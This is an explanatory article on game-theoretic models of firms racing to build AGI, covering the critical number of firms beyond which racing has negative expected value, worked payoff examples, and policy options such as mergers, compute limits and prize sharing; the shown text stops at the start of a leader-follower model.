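# Critical market size in AI races: when firms rationally pursue AGI despite negative expected value

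## Why a firm may join a race it expects to lose from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Technology companies are openly trying to build it, and some of their leaders have warned that it could end in catastrophe. Economists and political scientists have lately asked whether a firm can rationally pursue AGI while believing this. Several of their models have a cutoff beyond which every firm keeps racing, although each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, defines the best-known cutoff, the critical market size, as a number of competing firms.

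There is no agreed test for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can replace people on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The race models don't need a settled definition, but they do need a finish line that one firm crosses first, a reward for crossing it, and a danger that comes with it.

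The prize is what the first firm to reach AGI gains if no catastrophe follows. The catastrophe probability is the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe, and the shared loss is what a catastrophe costs each firm, whichever firm caused it. The models combine these into an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble with an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 300 has an expected value of 80 minus 60, or 20, so it is worth taking on average despite the risk of a large loss.

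### Two firms, a prize of 100 and a loss of 300

Suppose two identical firms each decide once whether to race, without seeing the other's choice. The first to build AGI wins a prize of 100. If either firm builds it, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 300. That chance is the same whichever firm wins and whether one or both race. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. For simplicity, research costs nothing.

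If neither firm races, nobody builds AGI and each gets 0. If one races alone, it faces the gamble just described and expects +20. Its rival cannot win the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so it expects 20 percent of −300, or −60. If both race, each has an expected gain of 40, half the lone racer's 80, and the same expected loss of 60, so each expects −20.

| One firm's expected payoff | Rival races | Rival stays out |
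|---|---|---|
| It races | −20 | +20 |
| It stays out | −60 | 0 |

The firm chooses only the row of the table, so it should compare its payoffs within each column. If the rival stays out, the firm gets 20 by racing and 0 by staying out. If the rival races, the firm gets −20 by racing and −60 by staying out. So the firm races whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get −20, when both could have had 0 by staying out.

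Both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm that dropped out would go from −20 to −60. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either firm could go from 0 to +20 by racing. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

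The firms race even though both know that the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent and that the loss would be 300. Trusting each other would not prevent the race, because a firm that fully believes its rival's promise to stay out knows it can get +20 by racing.

Some lab leaders have described roughly these preferences. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms developing a dangerous technology, begins with that exchange. The exchange fits a preference for a pause worth 0 over a race worth −20. It is weaker evidence that either man thinks his own firm's expected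 value from racing is negative, because a firm can also prefer a pause to a race with positive expected value.

### Worse than no AGI, better than staying out

In this example, a firm that races expects a payoff of −20. That is 20 less than the no-AGI baseline, the payoff of 0 it gets if nobody builds AGI. But it is 40 more than the staying-out payoff, the −60 it expects if its rival races and it does not. "Negative expected value" means negative relative to the baseline. The decision to race depends instead on the staying-out payoff, because once its rival is racing, a firm cannot bring about the baseline on its own.

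A little algebra shows where the 40 comes from. Write V for the prize, D for the shared loss and p for the catastrophe probability. Then, for a firm whose rival is racing:

- racing pays (1 − p)V/2 − pD
- staying out pays −pD
- the gain from racing is therefore (1 − p)V/2, which is half of 80

The shared loss cancels out. If it rises from 300 to 3,000, a firm with a racing rival still gains exactly 40 by joining, since −560 is better than −600. (With a loss that large, a firm would rather stay out if its rival does, so mutual restraint can hold.) Dziuda gave the same reason for joining to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they are in the market, so a firm loses nothing by taking part and can "hope to be the one that wins."

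That reasoning assumes that the firm's own entry doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. If a second racer makes everyone hurry and so raises that probability, joining is still better than staying out with these numbers, as long as the probability with two racers is below about 31 percent. Above that, the firm does better to stay out and accept the 20 percent risk that its rival creates alone.

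Economists ordinarily judge an investment against the alternative of not investing. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it did not. The definition does not require either figure to be positive. Gilbert also describes a familiar case in which a monopolist bids for a patent on a new technology because losing the bid would mean sharing its market with a rival. If the technology is only a slight improvement, the monopolist may well have been better off had it never been invented, but it still bids.

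An externality is a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. In the example, the firm that races alone gains 20 and inflicts an expected loss of 60 on its rival. If it had to pay for that loss, its total would be −40 and it would not race. In a textbook externality such as factory smoke, the people who suffer are outsiders. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the racers here are among the victims, each bearing the same loss. This restrains them a little, because the lone racer subtracts its own expected loss of 60 from its expected prize of 80, but it ignores its rival's loss of 60.

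The second firm to enter does a different kind of harm. Its entry adds nothing to the prize and, by assumption, nothing to the danger. The 40 it gains comes entirely from the first firm, whose expected value falls from +20 to −20. Competition pushes firms below zero in this example because racing firms divide the expected prize, while everyone bears the full expected loss of 60 once any firm races.

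Models of such contests come from the economics of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that spend money on research to win a prize that goes to the first to finish. More firms bring the invention sooner, and together they spend more than is jointly best for them. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition can lead to "excessively fast research". In Loury's race, though, a firm that stays out loses nothing, so firms enter only until expected profit falls to zero, and none races at an expected loss. The AGI models add a catastrophe that also harms firms that stay out, which puts the payoff from staying out below the baseline.

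### What a catastrophe takes from a firm

Not every model of an AGI race can produce a negative expected value. It depends on what the modeller lets a catastrophe destroy.

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe destroys only what the labs stand to receive at the end. Each lab's payoff is the sum of its expected share of the prize and the value of its business, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe occurs and by a discount for the time taken. All of these are positive, so the payoff is too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits are positive until a disaster permanently reduces them to zero. The worst possible payoff in both models is zero, so a firm's expected payoff can't be negative, however dangerous the race becomes.

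Under this way of counting, racing can still leave the firms worse off than if they had cooperated. In the two-firm example without the shared loss, the firms lose only the prize in a catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent if both develop carefully and 20 percent if either one rushes. Each firm then expects 47.5 if both are careful and 40 if both rush. A firm that rushes alone wins three times in four, so it expects 60 and its careful rival expects 20. Both therefore rush, and each expects 7.5 less than if both had been careful. Gan measures the damage in a similar way, by comparing the speed of racing labs with their speed under a single limit that binds every lab and is set at the level that is best for the labs jointly.

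In other models, a catastrophe makes the players lose more than the prize. Tan subtracts the same expected shared loss from the payoffs of whoever deploys AGI first and whoever comes second. Abraham and colleagues, whose players are two countries, impose a common loss on both once either has taken the faster and riskier path. Payoffs in these models can fall below zero, so it makes sense to ask at what point they do.

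The two approaches are more similar than they look, because the shared loss can represent the loss of something the firms already own. The original example can be restated so that each firm has an existing business worth 300 and a catastrophe wipes out everything. Each firm then has 300 if nobody builds AGI. If both race, each expects 80 percent of 350, which is 280. If only one races, it expects 320 and its rival expects 240. These payoffs are all positive, but subtracting the 300 that each firm started with gives 0, −20, +20 and −60, the same numbers as before, so the two versions are the same game measured from different baselines.

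In these models, whether a race can leave a firm worse off depends on what the firm gets when nobody builds. In Gan's formula, a lab receives a payoff only when AGI arrives, so a world without AGI is worth nothing and every race is better by construction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology, so a race can leave it worse off than stopping would have, even though its payoff never turns negative. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries is certain to build AGI, so their cautious outcome is a carefully built AGI, and a country that regrets the race regrets that AGI was built hastily.

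For a race to fall below the no-AGI baseline, the shared loss must also be large. With two firms and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, it must be more than twice the prize. An existing business is unlikely to be worth that much if AGI is the most valuable product ever made, and a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company. A loss that large has to include things that don't appear on a balance sheet, above all the lives of the people who own and run the firm, and those people have to take it into account when deciding whether to race.

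## The published model: a critical number of firms

In the two-firm example, the probability of catastrophe was 20 percent whether one firm raced or both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make this probability depend on how firms use their resources. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

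The National Bureau of Economic Research generally limits the full text of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues to subscribers. The public abstract and the University of Chicago's account of the work describe the setup and results without equations or proofs.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm chooses only once, so no firm can watch a rival's progress and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, they describe the model as adding market structure to a 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed.

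Firms in this model divide their resources between speed and safety, so whatever a firm adds to speed comes out of safety. In Gan's model, labs also use computing power to serve customers, and the share they spend on safety is fixed, so a lab that speeds up takes computing power from its customers instead. Racing is still dangerous in Gan's model because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before AI becomes very capable.

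### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Suppose an industry has 120 units of computing power. If three firms share it equally, each has 40 and might put half into speed, so 60 units go to speed and 60 to safety. If six firms share it equally, each has 20 and might put 60 percent into speed, so 72 units go to speed and 48 to safety. With six firms, AGI comes sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the total computing power is the same.

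These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report. Dividing an industry among more firms, or fragmentation, shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, so total speed and the probability of catastrophe both rise. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy.

Part of the reason is that speed does more for a firm with rivals. A firm alone in the race is certain to finish first, so speed only makes it finish sooner. When a firm has rivals, speed can also raise its chance of winning. In a race between two equal firms, each has a one-half chance of losing, and in a race among ten, that chance rises to nine tenths, so speed has more room to reduce it.

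*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which a race is most reckless with two competitors and becomes less reckless as more join, so adding firms does not make every dangerous race worse.

### The critical market size

In the 2026 model, each extra firm makes a catastrophe more likely and reduces every other firm's chance of winning the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below the critical market size and negative above it, where firms race anyway.

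Two statements about resources indicate that "market size" here means the number of firms, not sales. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues state that extra resources per firm have opposite effects on the probability of catastrophe above and below the critical market size. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that extra resources may improve safety where "there are fewer players". These statements are consistent if a small market is one with few firms.

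It is harder to tell whose expected value turns negative. The phrase "achieving AGI" suggests that it is the winner's, calculated before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will follow. But a firm has to choose its speed before it knows whether it will win. Its expected payoff is then lower than the winner's, because it may lose the race and still suffer the catastrophe.

The difference can be large. The table uses the same prize of 100 and shared loss of 300 as the earlier example, under the assumption that the catastrophe probability rises with the number of firms.

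| Firms racing | Catastrophe probability | Winner's expected payoff | Each firm's expected payoff before the winner is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +60 | +15 |
| 4 | 20% | +20 | −40 |
| 8 | 30% | −20 | −81 |

The cutoff lies between four and eight firms when measured by the winner's expected payoff, and between two and four when measured by a firm's expected payoff before the winner is known. The winner gets the whole prize however many firms compete, so its expected payoff falls only because more firms make AGI more dangerous. Before the winner is known, more firms also lower each firm's chance of winning, which alone can push its expected payoff below zero.

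In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in markets above the critical size race at an expected loss, whether the payoff is measured for the winner or before the winner is known. Winning is always better than losing, so if the winner's expected payoff is negative, a firm's expected payoff before the winner is known must be even lower. The choice of measure matters more for industries just below the cutoff. With four firms, the winner's expected payoff is positive, but each firm expects to lose 40 by taking part.

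Firms above the cutoff still race for the reason Dziuda gave, that a catastrophe would hit them even if they stayed out. With the eight firms in the table, this reason is only just strong enough. If each extra firm between four and eight adds 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, a firm expects −82.5 if it stays out while the other seven race, and −81.25 if it joins them. If its entry added 3 points instead, it would do better to stay out.

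### More resources for each firm

The fragmentation result holds the industry's total resources fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if every firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner. The probability of catastrophe then falls if the market is below the critical size and rises if it is above.

The first half of this is fairly intuitive, since firms with more resources can put more into safety alongside their work on capabilities, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. It is less obvious why the same resources would make AGI more dangerous when there are many firms.

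One possible explanation is that firms prefer gains sooner and losses later. A firm that expects to gain from the race has one reason to spend on speed: it shortens the wait for that gain. When every firm has more resources, the wait is shorter anyway, so this reason weakens and firms can shift toward safety. A firm that expects to lose has a reason to go slowly, because this postpones the loss. Since extra resources also shorten the wait in this case, going slowly postpones the loss by less, and firms shift toward speed.

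If this is the mechanism, the effect reverses where a firm's expected payoff, before the winner is known, crosses zero. The critical market size would then be the lower of the two cutoffs in the table, even though the phrase "achieving AGI" seems to suggest the higher one.

### Limits, mergers and support

Many proposals for governing AI would limit access to computing power. In this model, such a limit always delays AGI. It also makes AGI safer when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, the limit makes AGI more dangerous, because firms cut back on safety when they have less computing power.

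Even then, the limit might be worth having for a time. Suppose it cuts the chance of AGI within ten years from 80 to 50 percent, but raises the chance that AGI, if built, causes a catastrophe from 20 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe within ten years falls from 16 to 12.5 percent. But if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, the long-run chance of catastrophe is 25 percent with the limit and 20 percent without it. Whether the limit helps depends on what people do with the extra years.

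A regulator would also need to know whether the industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number. The critical number depends on the size of the prize and of the shared loss, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

Mergers avoid part of this problem because, in the model, having fewer firms lowers the probability of catastrophe even if total resources stay the same. Dziuda favours a combination of policies to "limit the number of competitors and then offer support". The order matters because a government subsidy to every firm would make AGI more dangerous while the industry was still above the critical market size, but safer after enough mergers. The subsidy would bring AGI sooner in both cases.

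Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitments and cautious public entry can each improve welfare "in some environments", but they do not recommend any of them for every industry.

### Promises, public projects and calls for regulation

In the two-firm example, one firm's promise to stay out could not stop the other from racing. Promises can have more effect in the published model, because firms choose how fast to go as well as whether to race. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off.

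The commitment has to be binding, and rivals have to see it before they choose their own speed. A firm that only announced a slower pace would be tempted to speed up again once its rivals had slowed. Gan is less optimistic about what one firm can do alone. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partway when a single lab holds back, and risk falls much less than under a common rule, a single speed limit that binds every lab.

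A government could also enter the race itself, with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. More competitors make the race riskier in the model, but that result is about firms competing for the prize, and a public project need not behave like one. According to the Harris School, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. It adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. A slow project would seldom finish first, so most of the benefit would probably come from its effect on the private firms.

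The model also bears on how to interpret AI companies' requests for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI wanted someone to slow the race, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). The same month, Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

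Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". If a firm is racing only because its rivals are, it can want a common rule out of self-interest, since the rule would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

That makes a sincere request plausible, but it doesn't rule out the critics' explanation. The details of the request help somewhat to distinguish the two. Among equally matched firms, a common speed limit delays the prize without changing any firm's chance of winning, so a firm that saw no danger would have little reason to ask for one. But a firm that is ahead might want the limit just to protect its lead. A rule that keeps new firms out is harder still to interpret, because in this model it both lowers the probability of catastrophe and raises every existing firm's chance of winning.

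## How such a cutoff is derived, step by step

A few lines of algebra can produce a critical number of firms. The model below is an illustration, far simpler than the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it does not use their numbers. It keeps the prize V, the shared loss D and the catastrophe probability p from the two-firm example, but has n identical firms racing.

### With a fixed probability of catastrophe

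Suppose that p is the same however many firms race. The two-firm formula then needs only one change, which is that each firm wins with probability 1/n instead of one half. A firm in the race has an expected value of

(1 − p)V/n − pD

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second stays put. They are equal when

n = (1 − p)V/(pD)

and with more firms than this, each expects to lose. If the loss is as large as the prize and p is 20 percent, the cutoff is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Two firms would each expect +0.2V, four would expect exactly 0, and eight would expect −0.1V. In the two-firm example the loss was three times the prize, which puts the cutoff at about 1.3. That is why one firm could race at a profit there and two could not.

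Thresholds of this kind are usually found by setting two payoffs equal, and their meaning depends on which two. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries racing to build superintelligence, finds its thresholds by equating a country's expected payoffs from a moratorium and from racing, two options the country can choose between. The cutoff here comes from comparing racing with the no-AGI baseline, which no firm can choose while its rivals race. Crossing this cutoff changes whether the firms end up better or worse off than that baseline, but not what they do.

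### When firms choose their speed

A fixed p leaves out the main worry about competition, that it makes firms careless. So let each firm choose a speed, and make three assumptions:

- A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. A firm going twice as fast as its only rival wins two times in three.
- The catastrophe probability is m times the winner's speed. The number m describes safety technology, and a lower m means that the same speed is less dangerous.
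- A prize or a loss counts the same whenever it comes, so speed is useful only for beating rivals.

The published model closest to this one is in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). Its players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance, a disaster harms every player, and in one version only the winner can cause it. That model is too complicated to solve by hand, so the paper computes the equilibria numerically, whereas the smaller model here has an exact solution.

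Suppose all n firms are going at the same speed, and one of them considers going 1 percent faster. This has three effects on its payoff:

- It wins more often. Its chance of winning rises by less than 1 percent of its old value, because its extra speed also adds to the total. The exact figure is b percent, where b = (n − 1)/n. This is worth b(1 − p)V.
- When it wins, a catastrophe is 1 percent more likely than before, so it loses the prize more often. This costs pV.
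- Those extra catastrophes also bring the shared loss, which costs pD.

All three amounts have the same small factor in front, 1 percent of 1/n, which cancels. Taking a win from a rival does not change the danger in itself, because the rival was going just as fast. In equilibrium the gain from a little more speed equals the cost:

b(1 − p)V = pV + pD

Writing d for D/V, the size of the loss relative to the prize, and solving for p gives

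p = b/(1 + d + b)

A firm's payoff has a single peak as its own speed varies, so a larger change of speed would not help it either.

More firms mean a higher b and so a higher p. With two firms, b is 1/2, and half of any extra speed is wasted diluting the firm's own share. With ten firms, b is 9/10, and nearly all of the extra speed takes wins from others. Each firm also ignores the losses its extra speed imposes on the others.

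To find the cutoff, put this p back into (1 − p)V/n − pD. The result is positive, zero or negative according to the sign of

1 + 2d − nd

which is zero at

n* = 2 + V/D

If the loss equals the prize, n* is 3. The table shows the equilibrium for that case and what a firm would get by staying out while its rivals kept their speeds.

| Firms racing | Catastrophe probability | Expected value of racing | Expected value of staying out |
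|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20V | −0.20V |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25V |
| 4 | 27.3% | −0.091V | −0.273V |
| 5 | 28.6% | −0.143V | −0.286V |

With two firms the probability is 20 percent, as in the fixed version, where the cutoff was 4. Here the cutoff is 3, because the third firm takes a share of the prize and also raises the probability to 25 percent. With four firms, dividing the prize would by itself reduce each firm's expected value to zero, and the extra danger lowers it by another 0.091V.

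Letting firms choose their speed can also raise their expected value. In the two-firm example, with a prize of 100 and a loss of 300, each firm expected −20 because the probability of the loss was fixed at 20 percent. If they could choose their speeds in this model, they would slow down until the probability was about 11 percent, and each would expect about +11. A third firm would raise the probability to about 14 percent and lower each firm's expected value to about −14.

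These figures are for a firm that does not yet know whether it will win. The winner's expected payoff, (1 − p)V − pD, never turns negative in this model, no matter how many firms race. When D equals V, the probability p approaches one third as the number of firms grows, and the winner still expects about +0.33V. A cutoff at which even the winner's expected payoff is negative would therefore require something this model lacks, although the published abstract can be read as describing such a cutoff.

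### Why no firm drops out

In every row of the table, racing beats staying out by (1 − p)V/n, the firm's expected prize. The shared loss drops out of this comparison, as it does in Tan's model, although it still affects how fast a firm goes once it has joined.

The comparison holds the rivals' speeds fixed. If they could see a firm leave before choosing their speeds, they would slow down, which would make leaving more attractive, but staying would still be better. When one of four firms leaves, the other three slow down until the probability is 25 percent, so the firm that left expects −0.25V, compared with −0.091V if it had stayed. In this model, staying is better for any number of firms and any size of loss.

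Economists have long studied contests in which a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in a raffle, and often call them Tullock contests, after Gordon Tullock. Normally such a contest cannot continue at an expected loss, since a player who expects to lose money can stay out and get zero. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Tullock noticed that his equilibrium broke down where it implied that contestants would together spend more than the prize was worth. In the race with four firms, the expected losses add up to about 1.09V and the expected prize to 0.73V, but the equilibrium still holds because staying out is no longer worth zero.

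Auction theory has a similar case. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti study sales in which a buyer who fails to get the object suffers a loss that depends on who gets it instead. A buyer's payoff from walking away therefore depends on what the others do. They show that the seller can extract money even from buyers who don't get the object.

All this assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a firm that joins at the same speed as everyone else doesn't increase the risk. In their main version, Jensen and colleagues instead give each player an independent chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins. Making that change here, with D equal to V, lowers the cutoff. Two firms would still each expect +0.10V. With three firms, each has a one-in-seven chance of causing a catastrophe, the total probability is about 37 percent, and each expects −0.16V.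 A firm that dropped out would now cut the total to about 27 percent, but it would then expect −0.27V, so it stays in.

Without an entry cost, nothing limits how many firms race, because an expected prize of (1 − p)V/n is always better than none. Suppose instead that each firm must pay 0.15V to enter, whether or not it wins. A fourth firm gains 0.182V by racing rather than staying out, so it enters. A fifth would gain less than 0.15V, so it stays out. The race therefore has four firms, and each expects a payoff of −0.241V after subtracting the entry cost.

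So an entry cost keeps some firms out but doesn't make the race profitable for those who join. It also lowers the cutoff, because the expected payoff after paying it is +0.05V with two firms and −0.15V with three.

### A larger loss or a larger prize

In the formula n* = 2 + V/D, a larger prize raises the cutoff and a larger loss lowers it. If the prize were ten times the loss, the race would be a losing one only with more than 12 firms. As the loss grows, the cutoff falls toward 2 but never reaches it.

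This can seem odd, because a larger loss also makes firms more careful. With three firms, the figures are as follows.

| Loss relative to prize | Cutoff | Catastrophe probability with three firms | Expected value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 37.7% | +0.170V |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30.8% | +0.077V |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 14.3% | −0.143V |
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.7% | −0.257V |

Firms slow down as the loss grows, but not enough to offset it. When the loss rises from one to ten times the prize, its probability falls by a factor of a little more than four. The expected loss therefore more than doubles, so a much safer race can still leave every firm worse off.

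A race can also be very dangerous when every firm has positive expected value, as the top row shows. The cutoff marks where firms expect to gain by their own estimates, and a firm that thinks it has little to lose will expect to gain even while it imposes a large risk on everyone else.

The cutoff always stays above 2 because of these particular formulas. With a fixed p, it can be below 2, as in the two-firm example, where firms had no way to slow down.

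### Better safety technology

If researchers find a way to halve m, any given speed becomes half as dangerous, and every firm responds by going twice as fast. The equilibrium probability stays the same, because m does not appear in p = b/(1 + d + b), and the cutoff doesn't change either.

The reason is that a firm's chance of winning depends only on its speed relative to the other firms. If m is halved and all firms double their speed, neither their chances of winning nor the danger they face changes. The firms are in effect choosing how much risk to take, and better technology only changes how fast they can go at a given level of risk.

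Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. For example, drivers who wear seat belts may drive faster because they feel safer. The response usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of the safety-performance trade-off, explains that competition can cancel all of it. Companies have a reason to turn each safety advance into performance because their rivals will do the same.

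The offset stops when firms cannot go any faster. With three firms and D equal to V, p is 25 percent. If m falls so far that even top speed carries only a 20 percent risk, all three go at top speed and p falls to 20 percent. It stays there if a fourth firm joins, because that firm cannot go any faster either. The model again has a fixed probability, and the cutoff rises from 3 to 4. From then on, any further improvement in safety lowers the risk.

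Modeling Cooperation concludes from the same pattern that small safety advances may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that are holding back somewhat have room to speed up, so it may take a large advance to make them safer.

Whether the offset is complete depends on how speed translates into chances of winning. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares contests decided by the ratio of the players' efforts, as here, with contests decided by the difference. In a difference contest, each extra unit of speed multiplies a firm's odds against a given rival by the same factor, however fast both already are. Gan uses the difference form, with arrival dates in place of effort.

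Better safety technology backfires if the small model is changed so that each extra unit of speed improves a firm's odds by the same amount. A lower m makes each unit less risky, but firms respond by speeding up so much that the total risk rises. Halving m halves the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. With three firms, the probability of catastrophe rises from 25 percent to 62.5 percent, and each firm's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.5V.

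But they have to go five times as fast to get there, and real firms would probably reach some limit first. Modeling Cooperation also finds that a safety advance can increase total risk under one rule for deciding the winner, but considers this very unlikely in practice. In Gan's calibrated model, which has a difference contest but also limits speed and builds up safety knowledge more slowly, the labs' response cancels only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. The small model is therefore a poor guide to the size of the offset, but it does show that we can't count the full benefit of a safety advance without knowing how firms will respond.

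### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize directly reduces the reward for winning, which better safety technology leaves unchanged. Suppose that if no catastrophe happens, the winner gets half the prize and all the firms that raced split the other half equally. Each firm's expected prize is still (1 − p)V/n, but firms gain less by winning, so they slow down.

The condition for going 1 percent faster changes in two places. The gain from winning more often falls to b(1 − p)V/2. The prize money at risk when the firm wins is now V/2 plus its share of the common half, V/(2n). Setting gain equal to cost gives

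p = b/(2 + 2d)

When D equals V, this is b/4. With three firms, the probability of catastrophe falls from 25 percent to 16.7 percent, and each firm's expected value rises from 0 to 0.11V. The expected value reaches zero when n² − 4n − 1 = 0, so the cutoff rises from 3 to about 4.2. With four firms, each firm's expected value rises from −0.091V to slightly above zero.

The firms lose nothing from this improvement, since they divide the same total prize. A firm above the old cutoff would gladly sign such an agreement if all its rivals did, but it would still rather race than stay out. If firms that stayed out also received a share of the common half, a firm would still gain by racing, but only half as much.

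The proposed Windfall Clause works similarly, except that the money goes to good causes instead of rivals. Firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Because the winner gives away part of its profits, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and firms cut back less on safety.

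The promise costs the winner something here, so firms will sign only if they value the donations to some extent. In a typical two-firm case, Bova and colleagues find that both firms do better by pledging the entire windfall if they consider the donation at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The firms consider a rival's victory 50 percent as bad. With more competitors, the race is more dangerous and each firm is less likely to win, so each expects a lower payoff without the clause. Firms are then willing to sign clauses they would otherwise have refused.

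In their model, the danger disappears if firms pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead. The small model gives the same result, because speed earns nothing when the whole prize is shared, so p falls to zero. Both results require every firm to be bound. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm gives up its winnings while its rivals keep theirs. They also discuss the harder problem that a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

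### What the small model leaves out

The small model has no discounting, so a prize in twenty years is worth as much as one tomorrow. A lone firm, or a group of firms bound by a common rule, would therefore go as slowly as possible, with almost no danger. In Gan's model, later payoffs are worth less, so even labs under a common rule have a reason to keep moving. If the small model included discounting, its cutoff would no longer be exactly 2 + V/D, because speed would also change how soon the firms receive their gains and losses.

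The derivation also assumes that the firms are identical. When one firm has an advantage, helping it can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power for one player can at first make a disaster more likely, because that player competes harder. If the subsidy is large enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so the favoured player can put its resources into safety and the probability of disaster falls toward zero. Counting firms doesn't capture this effect, because the number of players stays the same.

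Firms in the small model also learn nothing during the race. Each picks one speed at the start, and the danger of that speed never changes. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let safety improve at a steady rate while two firms develop, so a firm that pauses gives safety time to catch up. Each firm can also see its rival's progress and respond to it. A firm deciding whether to speed up therefore has to consider that its rival may do the same, whereas in the small model the rival's speed is already fixed.

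Finally, speed uses no resources in this model. Firms have no budget to divide, so the model cannot reproduce the published finding that the effect of extra computing power on safety reverses at the critical market size. Jensen and colleagues, whose players do pay for computing power, find that the effect depends instead on the technology. For identical players, more expensive computing power improves safety only if performance gains from extra computing would otherwise outpace safety gains, a condition that can hold or fail with just two firms.

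## A cutoff in the value of AGI: deploying first to avoid coming second

Tan fixes the number of players at two and asks how valuable AGI must be before one of them deploys it. Each player could deploy now and must decide whether to go first or let the other do so. Tan finds a range of values in which a player deploys first even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

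Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two firms. In the model, the value of AGI moves at random around a trend, as share prices do in standard finance models. The chance that AGI is safe rises with time spent on safety research, steeply at first and then more slowly. Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so the random movements don't affect the thresholds. This comparison also leaves out anything a player might gain by waiting for AGI to become safer.

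### The leader's payoff and the follower's

Call the player that deploys first the leader and the other the follower. The leader pays an investment cost I. Write q for the chance that AGI is safe, so that the catastrophe probability is 1 − q. If AGI is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value V and the leader keeps the rest. If it is not safe, each player suffers the shared loss D. The expected payoffs are:

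- leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

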